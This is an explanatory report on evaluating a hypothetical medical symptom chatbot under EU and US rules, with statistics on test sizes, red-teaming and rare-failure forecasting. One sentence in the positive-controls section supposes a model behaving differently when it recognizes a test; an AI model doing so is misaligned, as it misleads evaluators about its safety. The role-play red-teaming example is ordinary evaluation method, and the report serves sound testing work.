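The example test record includes the logs but no signed report. A signature would identify someone who can explain why the company stopped at 520 messages, though it wouldn't make the test better. The record contains nothing about different groups of users. The company would also have to justify a metric that counts a refusal to discuss symptoms as a success.

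Smaller companies may submit parts of this file on a simplified form, which notified bodies must accept. The regulation doesn't exempt these companies from demonstrating that the system complies.

### Self-assessment or a notified body

Whether anyone outside the company reads the file before the product goes on sale depends on the type of system.

Under internal control, which Annex VI describes, the provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17, examines its own technical file to see whether the AI system meets the requirements, and checks that its development process and its plans for monitoring the AI system match the file. It then signs a declaration of conformity. National authorities can demand the file later, but they don't approve the AI system beforehand.

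Under Annex VII, a notified body assesses the quality management system and the technical file, and refuses a certificate if the system doesn't comply. The European Commission's *Article 43* and the 2026 amendments assign systems to these routes as follows.

| Type of system | Who assesses it | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Biometric systems, such as face recognition | The provider or a notified body, if the provider has fully applied official standards; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
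| Other stand-alone high-risk systems, such as recruitment or credit scoring | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products under listed safety laws, such as medical devices or toys | Whoever the product law requires | August 2, 2028 |

Most kinds of stand-alone high-risk system fall in the second row. A company that sells software for ranking job applicants can therefore choose its own threshold, run its own test and decide whether the software passed, without an outside reviewer. The Commission can move these systems to notified-body review, but it must first consider how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether notified bodies have the capacity for the extra work.

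### The symptom chatbot's route

The chatbot would probably belong in the third row. Under the EU's Medical Devices Regulation, software is a device if its maker intends it for a medical purpose such as diagnosis. If it provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment, it falls at least into class IIa, and into a higher class if those decisions could cause serious harm or death. All of these classes require outside assessment by a notified body. The AI Act treats a device as high-risk if it needs such an assessment and either is an AI system or has one as a safety component.

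The act's list of stand-alone high-risk systems, Annex III, includes "emergency healthcare patient triage systems". This could mean only software that hospitals and ambulance services use, or it could also cover an app that tells people at home whether to go to hospital. *EU AI Act*, a June 2026 article by the law firm Arthur Cox, reports that the Commission has released draft guidelines on which systems are high-risk.

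Under the original act, a company whose product was on both lists could argue that it was allowed to assess the product itself. The 2026 regulation rewrote Article 43(3) to rule this out. A product on both lists now follows the procedure in the product law, which for the chatbot means assessment by a notified body. The rewritten paragraph doesn't specify which of the two starting dates applies, so a cautious company would prepare for December 2027.

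The company still has a reason to argue that its chatbot isn't a medical device. If that argument succeeded, the company would do its own conformity assessment if the chatbot counted as emergency triage, and might avoid the high-risk requirements altogether if it didn't. But that argument would be hard to reconcile with the chatbot's stated purpose, which is to tell people whether they need urgent care.

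### What the notified body can demand

The company can choose its notified body, but it has to declare that it hasn't made the same application to another one, so it can't apply to several at once and keep the most lenient assessment.

The European Commission's *Annex VII* sets out the notified body's powers, and the rewritten Article 43(3) applies most of them to medical devices. The notified body would receive the 520 messages, because it has full access to the training, validation and test data it needs for its task. It may require the company to supply more evidence or run more tests, such as collecting ten responses to each message. If the company's tests still don't satisfy it, the notified body must carry out adequate tests itself, "as appropriate".

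This goes further than what an injured user could get from a court under the new product liability directive, which covers only existing evidence. It also makes gaps in a test record less damaging, since the company can fill them while the review continues. But filling them causes delay and may produce a worse result, like the one the plaintiff's expert got in the US lawsuit.

If the notified body has exhausted all other reasonable means of verification, it can ask for the trained model itself, including its parameters, the numbers that determine its behavior. This could be difficult for a provider that rents its model from another developer, because it would have neither the parameters nor the training data. To address this, the amended act requires the provider and its supplier to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help the provider needs to comply. The notified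 body can also refuse a system because its training data don't meet the act's requirements. The system must then be retrained before the provider can apply again, and a provider that rents its model can't do that alone.

For AI in products, the 2026 regulation now requires the notified body to assess the quality management system required by Article 17 and to carry out periodic audits after approval. The notified body may test the AI system again during these audits. An audit could reveal that a company tested carefully once and then stopped.

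A substantial modification requires a new assessment. For systems that keep learning after release, the provider can avoid a new assessment by describing future changes in its original file, much as a manufacturer can with the FDA's predetermined change control plan. The company's file describes no planned changes, so if a new system prompt makes the chatbot's advice noticeably less cautious, the company should expect to need another assessment by the notified body.

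The AI Act's requirements add to those of device law, so the company would still have to give the notified body a clinical evaluation. A clinical study like the one the FDA would probably ask for could be used under both laws, and the act allows a provider to combine its risk management and quality procedures with those that device law already requires.

### What a harmonised standard would settle

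Words like "appropriate" give a provider little guidance, and EU product law normally supplies the detail through harmonised standards, which are technical documents from recognized standards bodies, chiefly CEN and CENELEC. The European Commission described the process in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. The Commission requests a standard, the standards bodies write it, and the Commission reviews it. If the review is favorable, the Commission publishes a reference to the standard in the EU's Official Journal.

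Once the standard is published in the journal, Article 40 of the act presumes that a system conforming to it meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The company can then show that it followed the standard instead of having to persuade the assessor that its testing method was adequate, and anyone who disagrees has to explain why following the standard wasn't enough. In its formal request to the standards bodies, the European Commission noted that a standard, or part of one, supports a presumption only for the requirements in Articles 9 to 15 that it covers.

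CEN and CENELEC appear to have finished only one of the requested standards so far, EN 18286 on quality management. It took legal effect on October 14, 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. It changes little for testing, although CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) announced that "This standard changes everything." The standard supports Article 17, so it helps a company show that its procedures are in order. *The first draft AI Act standard for public consultation*, by the law firm CMS, describes the draft as a set of controls on governance, documentation and evidence that an auditor can check. An auditor could confirm that the invented company has a procedure for choosing its sample size and followed it, even if the sample was too small.

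The standards closer to the substance of testing were further behind. Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* (2026) gave their status in July:

- drafts on terminology, risk management, cybersecurity and logging were out for public consultation;
- a draft on computer vision had completed its consultation, and the drafters were working through the comments;
- drafts on bias and on data quality were with the Commission, with consultations expected in September.

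The list has no entry for accuracy and robustness, the subject that matters most for the 520 conversations. Neither Danish Standards nor CEN-CENELEC mentions a minimum number of tests or a prescribed method when describing any of these documents. Outside the official program, appliedAI Institute's *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity* recommends the international specification ISO/IEC TS 4213 for its overview of statistical metrics for classification systems. The company could use those metrics once someone has assigned each response a level of urgency.

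If a standard eventually specifies how many test conversations are enough, the committee that writes it will have made a decision with nearly the force of law. Outsiders have had trouble following how these standards are developed. In *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, published on November 27, 2026, European Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho asked the Commission to make the process more open.

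The standards may also arrive too late. *Digital Omnibus on AI* (Niestadt, 2026), a briefing for the European Parliament, explains that the Commission first proposed to start the high-risk duties only once standards or similar tools were available, with a final deadline for each group of systems. The final regulation has fixed dates instead, so the duties will begin whether or not the standards are ready. If standards are missing, the Commission can write "common specifications", which have a similar legal effect. Without either, the company must describe in its technical file how it met each requirement, and defend that description without a presumption in its favor.

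The absence of standards also limits the choice of assessment route. A maker of face recognition software can't assess its own product until harmonised standards or common specifications cover the requirements. Some product laws let manufacturers skip outside assessment if they follow harmonised standards. When the product contains AI, they may do so only if such standards or common specifications also cover all of the act's technical requirements, and EN 18286 falls far short of covering them all.

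### Who chooses the acceptable failure rate

The act sets no maximum failure rate. Article 9 requires that the remaining risk "is judged to be acceptable" but doesn't specify who judges it.

In practice the provider decides first, by choosing the threshold. For a recruitment tool under internal control, nobody else has to agree before the product goes on sale. For the chatbot, the notified body reviews that decision using the Medical Devices Regulation's criterion that a risk is acceptable only if the benefit to patients outweighs it. After release, a national authority or a court hearing an injury claim can disagree with these decisions.

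Suppose the company proposes a threshold of one dangerous answer in 200 urgent conversations. Using the figures invented earlier for the negligence claim, that would allow 500 dangerous answers and five serious injuries a year. A threshold of one in 1,000 would reduce these to 100 answers and one injury. The notified body would want to know what meeting the stricter threshold would require, including how many more unnecessary referrals it would cause. It would also need a comparison, such as a telephone line staffed by nurses. One in 200 might be a good result if the nurses do worse, but a bad one if they almost never miss a heart attack.

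This kind of weighing works reasonably well for injuries, which people can count, but less well for the other harms that Article 9 covers, such as violations of fundamental rights. A provider can measure how much more often its recruitment tool rejects qualified women than qualified men, though there is no accepted formula for how large a difference the tool's convenience would justify.

A standard could set a threshold for one kind of product, though a single threshold for all high-risk systems would make little sense because the category covers everything from toys to exam grading. The FDA created requirements for one type of device when it authorized IDx-DR, and a European standard for symptom checkers could do something similar. Until one exists, two companies with identical chatbots could set thresholds ten times apart and each call its own appropriate.

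### Possible changes for medical AI

The procedure for the chatbot could change before August 2028. Annex I of the AI Act lists product laws in two sections. The act's technical requirements apply directly to products covered by the laws in Section A. Almost none of the act applies to products under Section B, and the Commission has to write similar requirements into those product laws instead. The 2026 regulation moved machinery from Section A to Section B but left medical devices in Section A.

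In December 2025 the Commission proposed moving medical devices as well, as part of a wider reform of device law. According to Niestadt's briefing, the Standing Committee of European Doctors warned that revising laws like this one could make the act's safeguards for high-risk AI inapplicable. The risk is greatest between the move and the adoption of new rules. The chatbot would still need a notified body if it stayed in class IIa or above, and that body would still examine clinical evidence. But the duty to test against thresholds set in advance would no longer apply directly, and the company would have to wait to see whether the Commission restored it. The reform would also change how device law classifies software, and that classification determines whether a product needs a notified body.

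Even if the reform fails, the 2026 regulation lets the Commission waive individual AI Act requirements where a Section A law already protects people equally well. By August 2, 2027, the Commission must adopt decisions specifying these cases. This would remove some duplication, but the company can't yet be certain which of the act's testing rules will still apply.

A company that lawfully releases the chatbot in Europe before the starting date can also keep selling it without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. So in the German lawsuit imagined earlier, over a chatbot released in 2027, the user couldn't yet rely on a breach of these testing duties if only the 2028 date applied.

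### General-purpose models

The chatbot may run on a general-purpose model, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other companies build into their products. The AI Act requires no conformity assessment for such models, so a developer can release one without anybody's approval. But under Article 55, developers of models with "systemic risk" must evaluate them using standardized protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. They must also carry out and document adversarial testing, in which testers try to provoke dangerous behavior. The act presumes systemic risk if training took more than 10^25 computing operations.

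These evaluations test for large-scale dangers, such as help with biological weapons or a loss of human control. A model could do well on all of them and still tell somebody with chest pain to lie down for a while. The symptom chatbot's maker therefore can't substitute the model developer's evaluations for its own.

Developers can follow a voluntary Code of Practice, completed in July 2025, to show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter is more specific than Article 9 about the quality of tests. Signatories commit to evaluations with high scientific and technical rigor, which has three parts. Internal validity means the result is sound for the test the developer ran. Signs of this include a large enough sample, measures of statistical significance and power, and repeated runs under varied conditions. External validity means the result is a reasonable guide to how the model behaves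 outside the test. Reproducibility means somebody with the same data, code and conditions would get consistent results.

The code sets no minimum sample size either. By its criteria, the 520 conversations are strongest on reproducibility, because the company kept the messages, settings and version number. They are weak on external validity, because the file doesn't include an explanation of how the messages relate to what users write.

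Signatories report their results to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. In each report, they must explain why they consider the remaining risk acceptable under criteria they set themselves. They must also include at least five randomly chosen examples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and the AI Office can ask for more. Five examples are enough to show what a test looked like, but they're a poor check on the scoring. If a scoring model scored one response in 50 wrongly, five random examples would include a mistake only about 10% of the time.

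The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) examines a commitment under which signatories must assign responsibility within the company for overseeing, owning, monitoring and checking systemic risks. They must give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Computing power matters for testing because an evaluation team that can't get computing time will run fewer trials.

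Signing the code has less legal effect than following a harmonised standard. The 2026 regulation confirms that codes of practice create no presumption of conformity, though developers can rely on a code that the Commission has assessed as adequate.

Under Article 92, the AI Office can evaluate a general-purpose model itself instead of relying on the developer's results. It can do so if the documents it has obtained aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, particularly after a warning from the act's scientific panel. It can appoint independent experts and request access to the model, including its source code. A developer that refuses access can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. According to the law firm Cooley, the AI Office's enforcement powers kept their original starting date of August 2, 2026,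 so they already apply, more than a year before the first duties for high-risk systems.

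## How many test runs are needed for which claim

Neither the FDA's draft guidance nor the EU AI Act sets a minimum number of test conversations, and Rule 702 requires only "sufficient" data. The number the company needs depends on the failure rate it wants to rule out, and a short calculation gives it if no test conversation fails.

### What a clean result rules out

Suppose the chatbot gives dangerous advice with probability *p* in each urgent conversation. The probability that it gives none is 1 − *p* for one conversation and (1 − *p*)ⁿ for *n* independent conversations. If a chatbot fails in one of every 1,000 conversations on average, its chance of completing 520 without a failure is 0.999⁵²⁰, or 59.4%. A chatbot with that failure rate would therefore produce the company's clean result more often than not.

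The upper confidence bound is the failure rate *p* at which a clean result would happen only 5% of the time, the conventional threshold. Solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05 gives *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), which for 520 conversations is 0.57%, or one in 174.

The bound is about 3/*n*, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3 and, for small *p*, the logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*. Hanley and Lippman-Hand made this "rule of three" well known in a 1983 medical paper. In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) urged surgeons to remember it whenever somebody reports a complication rate of zero. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, regulatory guidance calls for the rule when a company has to state how common a side effect is and it was reported only after the drug went on sale.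 A device reviewer would probably expect the same calculation for a chatbot.

| Failure rate to rule out | Dangerous answers per million urgent conversations | Chance that 520 trials are all clean | Clean trials needed for 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 10,000 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 100 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 10 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

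Ruling out a rate ten times lower always takes about ten times as many trials.

The last column assumes that no trial fails. If the company wants to allow for one failure and still rule out a failure rate of one in 1,000, it needs 4,742 trials. It has to choose that number in advance. If it plans 2,995 trials, sees one failure and then extends the test to 4,742, it gives a bad chatbot two chances to pass. The chance of passing a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 trials rises from 5% to nearly 8%.

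### What 95% confidence means

The 95% means that if testers calculate bounds this way, at least 95% of their bounds will be at or above the true failure rate. It doesn't mean there is a 95% probability that this chatbot fails less than once in 174 conversations. To calculate that probability, someone would also have to specify how likely they thought different failure rates were before the test.

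Prior beliefs about the risk can change the answer a great deal. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) returns to an example from the 1983 paper. An established contrast agent, a substance given to patients before a scan, causes serious reactions in 15 of every 10,000 patients. Doctors try a new one on 167 patients and see no reactions. The rule of three gives an upper bound of 1.8%, which is twelve times the risk of the old agent. But suppose the doctors expected the new agent to be about as risky as the old one, and were 95% sure that it was less than five times as risky. After the 167 patients, they should be 95% sure that the risk is below 0.11%. This limit is so much lower mainly because of what the doctors already believed.

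Starting from a supposedly neutral belief doesn't solve the problem, because statisticians use several, and Winkler and colleagues show that they give very different limits when no event has occurred. The ordinary confidence bound helps a regulator by keeping the company's optimism out of the calculation. A civil jury applies a lower standard. A juror who began by thinking every failure rate equally likely would conclude from 520 clean trials that the rate is more likely than not below one in 752. But hardly anyone would start with that belief, because it gives even odds that the chatbot fails more than half the time.

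The bound can also mislead people who use it as an estimate. Smith's newborn daughter was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening program, after about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the rule-of-three bound as the false-positive rate gave a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, compared with 5.3% using the average rate that the researchers considered realistic. The bound overstated the test's error rate, which made the positive result look less serious. For the same reason, the company's bound of one in 174 is useful for ruling out higher failure rates but is a poor estimate of how often the chatbot fails.

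### Related messages count for less

All of this assumes the 520 conversations are independent. Suppose staff thought up 52 cases and worded each in ten ways. If the chatbot handles one version of a case well, it will probably handle the other nine well, so those nine add less information than nine new cases would.

Statisticians describe how closely the results within a case go together with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if messages about the same case are no more alike in outcome than any others, and 1 if they all pass or fail together. With *m* messages per case, the effective sample size is

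*n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)ρ]

With ten messages per case and a ρ of only 0.1, the 520 conversations carry about as much information as 274 independent ones, and the upper bound rises from one in 174 to one in 92. If ρ were 1, they would carry only as much information as 52 independent conversations, and the bound would be one in 18.

Kaur notes that this formula is an approximation and recommends a beta-binomial model, which lets the failure rate vary from case to case. For the 52 cases with a ρ of 0.1, that model gives a bound of about one in 120, so the approximation is somewhat too pessimistic here, though it adjusts the bound in the right direction.

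The company can't estimate ρ from a clean result, because there are no failures to check for clustering. It would have to estimate ρ from an earlier version that failed more often, or argue for a value based on how staff wrote the messages. Its file doesn't document either approach.

### A scorer that misses failures

*Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, recommends asking two questions about any study that found no adverse effects: how thorough were the detection methods, and how many patients did the researchers study and for how long? For the chatbot, the thoroughness of detection depends on the scoring model.

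If the scorer misses a fifth of dangerous responses, a chatbot that fails once in 1,000 times will appear to fail only 0.8 times in 1,000. Ruling out a true failure rate of one in 1,000 then takes 2,995 / 0.8, or about 3,744, clean trials, and the upper bound on the failure rate from the company's 520 clean trials rises to one in 139. The miss rate is also an estimate. If physicians collect 100 dangerous responses and the scorer catches 80, its real detection rate could plausibly be as low as 71%, in which case the company needs about 4,230 clean trials.

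False alarms also matter when the failure rate is low. A scorer that wrongly flags one in 1,000 harmless responses would flag about three in 2,995 even if the chatbot were perfect. The company can identify these false alarms with little work by having a physician read every flagged response. Finding missed failures takes much more work because they are among the thousands of responses that the scorer passed.

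### Failures per message and per response

The plaintiff's expert found 26 dangerous responses in 5,200 trials, a rate of 0.5%. These could have come from 26 different messages, in which case 5% of messages can produce dangerous advice, or from just three messages, which is 0.6%. The repair depends on which is true. The company could fix three messages by finding out what they have in common, while 26 scattered failures suggest that the chatbot is slightly unreliable on many kinds of message.

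Repeating the 520 messages also doesn't give the expert 5,200 independent ones. The repetitions provide a lot of evidence about how the chatbot responds to those messages, but none about how it responds to messages that staff never wrote.

Anthropic's figure for Claude 2 was four prompts out of 328. Kaur calculates that this gives a 95% interval of 0.33% to 3.09% for the rate per prompt, but the figure does not support an interval for the rate per response. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials.

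### Comparing two versions

Companies often want to claim that a new version is safer than the old one, or at least no worse. Supporting either claim takes more test runs than estimating an upper limit on one version's failure rate, because chance affects both versions' results.

Suppose the old chatbot fails once in 100 urgent conversations and the new one once in 200. According to Kaur, the company needs about 3,679 trials of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting that improvement (80% power), using a one-sided test at the 5% level. With 520 trials of each, the chance is only about 23%. Showing that a single version fails less than once in 100 times takes only 299 trials, if none of them fail.

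A test with too few runs to reliably detect an improvement would usually miss a deterioration of the same size, so "we found no significant difference" is a poor argument that an update is safe. *Certifying Compressed Language Models* (Singh, 2026) audited 16 claims that a compressed model, one stored with less numerical precision to make it cheaper to run, was as good as the original. None of the claims stated in advance how large a difference would still count as equivalent. Models with similar overall scores can also differ on many individual problems. In one experiment, two compressed versions of the same model scored within 0.6 percentage points of each other on 1,000 math problems, but on almost 18% of the problems, one version was right and the other was wrong.

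The remedy is to choose a margin in advance, send the same items to both versions and count how often the outcomes differ. Under Singh's method, the number of items needed for 80% power is roughly

(2.49 × √*d* / *m*)²

where *d* is the share of items on which the two versions differ and *m* is now the margin. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, it typically takes about 2,164 items to show that two models are within two percentage points of each other. Treating the two runs as separate samples would require 7,727.

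The same formula gives a much larger number for the symptom chatbot. The company would need about 31,000 messages to show that an update adds no more than one dangerous answer per 1,000 urgent conversations, if the old and new versions differ on one message in 200. The number is large mostly because the margin is small, since halving the margin quadruples the number of messages needed.

### How far a clean result should change a decision

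A reviewer might believe the chatbot fails in either 1 in 1,000 or 1 in 2,000 urgent conversations, and would approve it only if the lower rate is correct. The chance of 520 trials without a failure is 59.4% at the higher rate and 77.1% at the lower rate. Dividing the first by the second gives a likelihood ratio of 0.77, the same kind of figure that DNA software reports. A ratio of 1 would be no evidence either way. If the reviewer considered the two rates equally likely before the test, the result lowers the chance that the higher rate is correct from 50% to 44%.

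The same record is much stronger evidence about common failures. If the failure rate is either one in 100 or one in 200, the likelihood ratio is 0.07, and the probability of the higher rate falls from 50% to about 7%.

A single failure can also be weaker evidence than it seems. If a chatbot's failure rate is equally likely to be one in 1,000 or one in 2,000, one dangerous response in 520 trials raises the chance of the higher rate from 50% to only 61%. If the choice is between one in 100 and one in 200, a single failure favors the lower rate, because a chatbot with the higher rate would have failed about five times. Kaur calculates that when 520 trials are used to choose between one rate and half that rate, a clean result and a single failure are equally strong evidence if the higher rate is about one in 750. Above that rate, the clean result is stronger. Still, one failure that other testers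 can reproduce proves that the chatbot can give dangerous advice, while no number of clean trials can prove that it can't.

How low the ratio must be depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be. In Kaur's example, a regulator considers approving an unsafe model 100 times as bad as delaying a safe one and starts with even odds, so it needs a ratio of 0.01 or less. Reaching that ratio takes 915 clean trials to distinguish a rate of one in 100 from half that rate, 9,204 for one in 1,000 and 92,097 for one in 10,000. The company's 520 trials would be too few even in the first case. A civil jury treats a wrong verdict for either side as about equally bad, so a much smaller shift in the odds could decide a close case.

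### Eight evaluation suites

Kaur, who works at APIsec Research Labs, applied these calculations to eight widely used sets of safety tests. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts, the same number as the example test record. Seven of the eight sets are large enough that a run with no failures would rule out a failure rate of one in 100 with 95% confidence. None is large enough to rule out a rate of one in 1,000, which requires 2,995 items, because the largest has only 2,100. Their power to detect a drop in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% ranges from 15% to 59%, so none reaches 80%.

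These figures reflect the sizes of the suites, not the quality of their questions. Kaur assumed the failure rates, used the same ones for every suite and treated the prompts as independent. The suites also measure different things. XSTest's 250 safe prompts check whether a model refuses harmless requests, while SafetyBench is a multiple-choice quiz. Kaur argues that they can be put on one scale because developers use all of them to support the same kind of claim about release.

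Kaur also argues that some failures are too rare for this kind of testing. If there are two possible failure rates, one twice the other, and the higher is below about 1.4 in 100,000, then even 100,000 trials without a failure would not halve the odds that the higher rate is the true one. The limit of 100,000 trials is an assumption, and it looks low if we count only the cost of the responses, which is $1,000 at one cent each. But because the trials have to be nearly independent, they need 100,000 different messages that resemble what users write. Writing those messages and checking the scoring would cost far more than running the chatbot.

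### Why attack success isn't enough

One way around the limit is to make each trial more revealing. In red-teaming, skilled testers try to provoke the unwanted behavior, and developers often report the share of attempts that succeed. A high success rate seems to show that the testers are good and that their failure to provoke the behavior in a particular model is reassuring.

That depends on how often they also succeed against models that are acceptably safe. Suppose that a team can get dangerous advice from 90% of unsafe chatbots. Kaur gives some illustrative figures for what its failure would then mean:

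- If the team also succeeds against 10% of acceptable chatbots, a failed attempt has a likelihood ratio of 0.1 / 0.9, or one in nine.
- If it succeeds against 85% of them, the ratio is 0.1 / 0.15, or two in three.
- If it succeeds against 90% of them, the ratio is 1, and the failure is no evidence at all.

The attack success rate against unsafe chatbots is 90% in every case. A team could reach that rate by asking the symptom chatbot to write lines for an actor playing a careless doctor. Nearly any chatbot would write them, including one that never gives a real patient bad advice.

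A failed attempt by the first team is evidence as strong as about 4,400 clean prompts would be for telling a rate of one in 1,000 from one in 2,000. An "attempt" here means a whole campaign. A tester who sends 100 messages, choosing each in light of the last response, has run one trial, because an approach that fails early affects the rest of the campaign. For a second trial, the company needs another tester to start over without the first tester's notes. Kaur thinks evaluators are most likely to misuse these formulas in their own favor by counting each message in a campaign as a trial.

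### Positive controls

To measure how often a test catches unsafe models, testers have to run it on positive controls, which are models they know have the unwanted behavior. According to Kaur, laboratories routinely build such models, but almost none report how often their tests catch them.

The invented company could make a deliberately flawed version of its chatbot in an afternoon. It could write a system prompt that makes the chatbot play down symptoms, and have physicians adjust and check it until about one response in 20 is dangerous. It would then send this version the same 520 messages and score the responses with the same model. The scoring model should flag about 26 responses. If it flags 13, it is probably missing around half of the dangerous ones. If it flags none, the original clean result is worthless as evidence. Almost nothing else would improve the example test record as much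 for the money.

A control can still make the test look better than it is. A chatbot that staff have broken on purpose may write "it's nothing, go and lie down", which any scorer would catch, while the real product's worst answers are more like "see a doctor tomorrow". The control is also misleading if the real model behaves differently when it recognizes a test. Even a good control supplies only one of the two rates in the likelihood ratio. The company also needs to know how often the test would flag an acceptable chatbot. If it can't measure that, Kaur recommends using the highest plausible figure, which understates the strength of the evidence.

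### Sampling where failures are likely

The formulas above assume that testers draw their messages at random. If failures are concentrated in a few kinds of message, testers can learn more through importance sampling, which means sending extra messages of those kinds and correcting for it afterwards. Suppose one urgent message in 20 mentions jaw pain, and the company raises that to one in two for the test. These messages are then ten times as common in the test as in real use, so each failure on one of them counts as a tenth of a failure. Each failure on any other message counts as 1.9 failures.

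In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) tested three fairly small models on grade-school math. They took nine word problems and varied the names and numbers to make about 100,000 versions of each. The failures clustered on certain values. On a problem about juggling balls, 82% of one model's errors came when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7. The researchers' program started with random versions, recorded which values led to errors, shifted its sampling toward those values and repeated this ten times. It then estimated the overall failure rate, weighting the results to correct for the shifted sampling.

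Most of the estimates needed less than half as many runs as random sampling to reach the same precision. The best needed 1/156 as many, though some needed no fewer. The method also distinguished between models that looked equally good, such as two that failed on 0.025% and 0.061% of the versions of one problem.

It would probably achieve less on the symptom chatbot. The largest gains came when the researchers took a majority vote over many answers, which removes random errors but leaves systematic ones. For the model with the 156-fold gain, voting over four answers instead of 16 gave almost no gain, and a user with chest pain gets only one answer. Every math problem also has a known answer and a short list of parts to vary, whereas users can describe symptoms in any way they like. The weights would be wrong if the company didn't know how common jaw pain is among real users. Most importantly,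 the program learns from failures, and the company has found none for it to start from. Kim and colleagues left out combinations of model and problem that had too few errors.

### Forecasting from near misses

A message that has never produced a dangerous response may still be close to producing one. Jones, Tong and colleagues used this in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) to predict failures too rare to appear in their tests. Most of the researchers worked at Anthropic, and they tested the company's own Claude models.

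In one study, researchers generated 100,000 requests for instructions about each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each request, they calculated the probability *p* that the model would write a specific harmful sentence, which a developer can compute from the probabilities the model assigns to each word. From samples of 100 to 1,000 requests, they kept the ten with the highest probabilities. When −log(−log *p*) is plotted against the logarithm of the number of requests, these ten points lie close to a straight line. Extending the line predicts the highest probability in a much larger set of requests.

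When the researchers used 900 requests to predict the worst of 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all sample sizes, 72% were. Some of the others missed badly, since the average error was about fiftyfold. The forecasts were too low, making the model look safer than it was, 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. In a smaller and more realistic experiment, the researchers sampled at least 100 full responses to each request and counted those with a telltale keyword. The average error there was about 1.5-fold.

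The company could send each of its 520 messages 100 times, which would cost $520 at one cent per response. Some messages might fail two or three times in 100, and the company could use those rates to forecast how often the worst message among, say, 50,000 would fail. It can't make this forecast from the existing record, which has only one response per message and therefore no failure probabilities to rank. The forecast would depend heavily on ten messages, and it would apply only to users who write the same kinds of messages as staff did. Jones and colleagues didn't test what happens when the kinds of request change. Their largest forecasts covered about 1,000 times as many requests as the samples behind them, and a forecast for a product with millions of users would have to cover a larger multiple.

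Other methods are at an earlier stage or save less. *Cer-Eval* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) chooses each new test question according to where the results so far are most uncertain. It needed 20% to 40% fewer questions to measure the ordinary accuracy of OpenAI's GPT-4o, but the researchers weren't looking for rare failures. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (Dorman, Gillman and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that repeatedly rewrites the end of a response, favoring changes that make it more unusual, then corrects for that preference. The researchers used it to measure how often a tiny model trained on children's stories wrote something hard to read, and they expect that applying it to commercial models will take a lot more work.

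Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, compared ways of estimating probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. The methods that searched for inputs causing the rare output often found none and gave an estimate of exactly zero, even in models with no more than four layers, which are far smaller than any commercial chatbot. A leading alternative avoided zeros but tended to overestimate the probability. An expert who presents a failure rate from any of these methods should therefore show that the method finds failures in a model known to have them, particularly if the estimate is zero.

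## Whether a test gives the same result when repeated

A failure rate is of little use to a court or a regulator unless running the test again would give about the same rate. A result is repeatable if the same team gets it again on the same setup, and reproducible if it also holds with a different team or a different setup.

### What has to stay the same

"The same result" can mean the same response, the same score or the same conclusion. If the company sends its chest-pain message twice, the chatbot might write "Call an ambulance now" the first time and "This could be a heart attack, so please phone 911" the second. These responses differ but get the same score. One run of the 520 messages might produce no dangerous responses and the next might produce three. Those scores differ, but both support the conclusion that the chatbot gives dangerous advice in response to fewer than one in 50 messages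 like these.

Most decisions depend on the test's conclusion. Rule 702 requires a reliable method, the FDA compares a confidence interval with a threshold, and the EU AI Act requires a system to perform consistently for its purpose. None of them requires a chatbot to give the same answer word for word each time. The exact score matters when a result is close to the pass mark. If the company allowed two failures per run, a chatbot that averages two failures would pass only about two runs in three.

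When a lawsuit is about one conversation, the exact wording matters. Only a saved transcript can show what the chatbot told the plaintiff, because a rerun may produce a different answer.

### Random sampling

A model's probabilities for the next token, or small piece of text, depend on the temperature setting. If *z*ᵢ is the model's score for candidate *i* and *T* is the temperature, the probability of choosing that candidate is

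e^(*z*ᵢ/*T*) / Σⱼ e^(*z*ⱼ/*T*)

Suppose the chatbot has written "see a doctor" and, at a temperature of 1, the next word has a 60% chance of being "today" and a 40% chance of being "tomorrow". At a temperature of 0.5, the chances become 69% and 31%, and at 0.1 they become 98% and 2%. At zero, the software always picks "today".

That makes the test easier to repeat, but it can hide the failure the company is looking for. If the chatbot runs at a temperature of 1 for customers, four in ten will read "tomorrow", and a tester at zero will never see it. The setting can also change average performance. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports that one coding model solved 31.4% of a set of programming tasks at a temperature of 1 and only 20.4% at zero. The company should test at the temperature its customers get and repeat messages to account for the randomness.

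### Rounding and server load

Even at temperature zero, responses can differ. Computers keep a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, gives an extreme example: (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ comes out as 0, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) comes out as 0.1.

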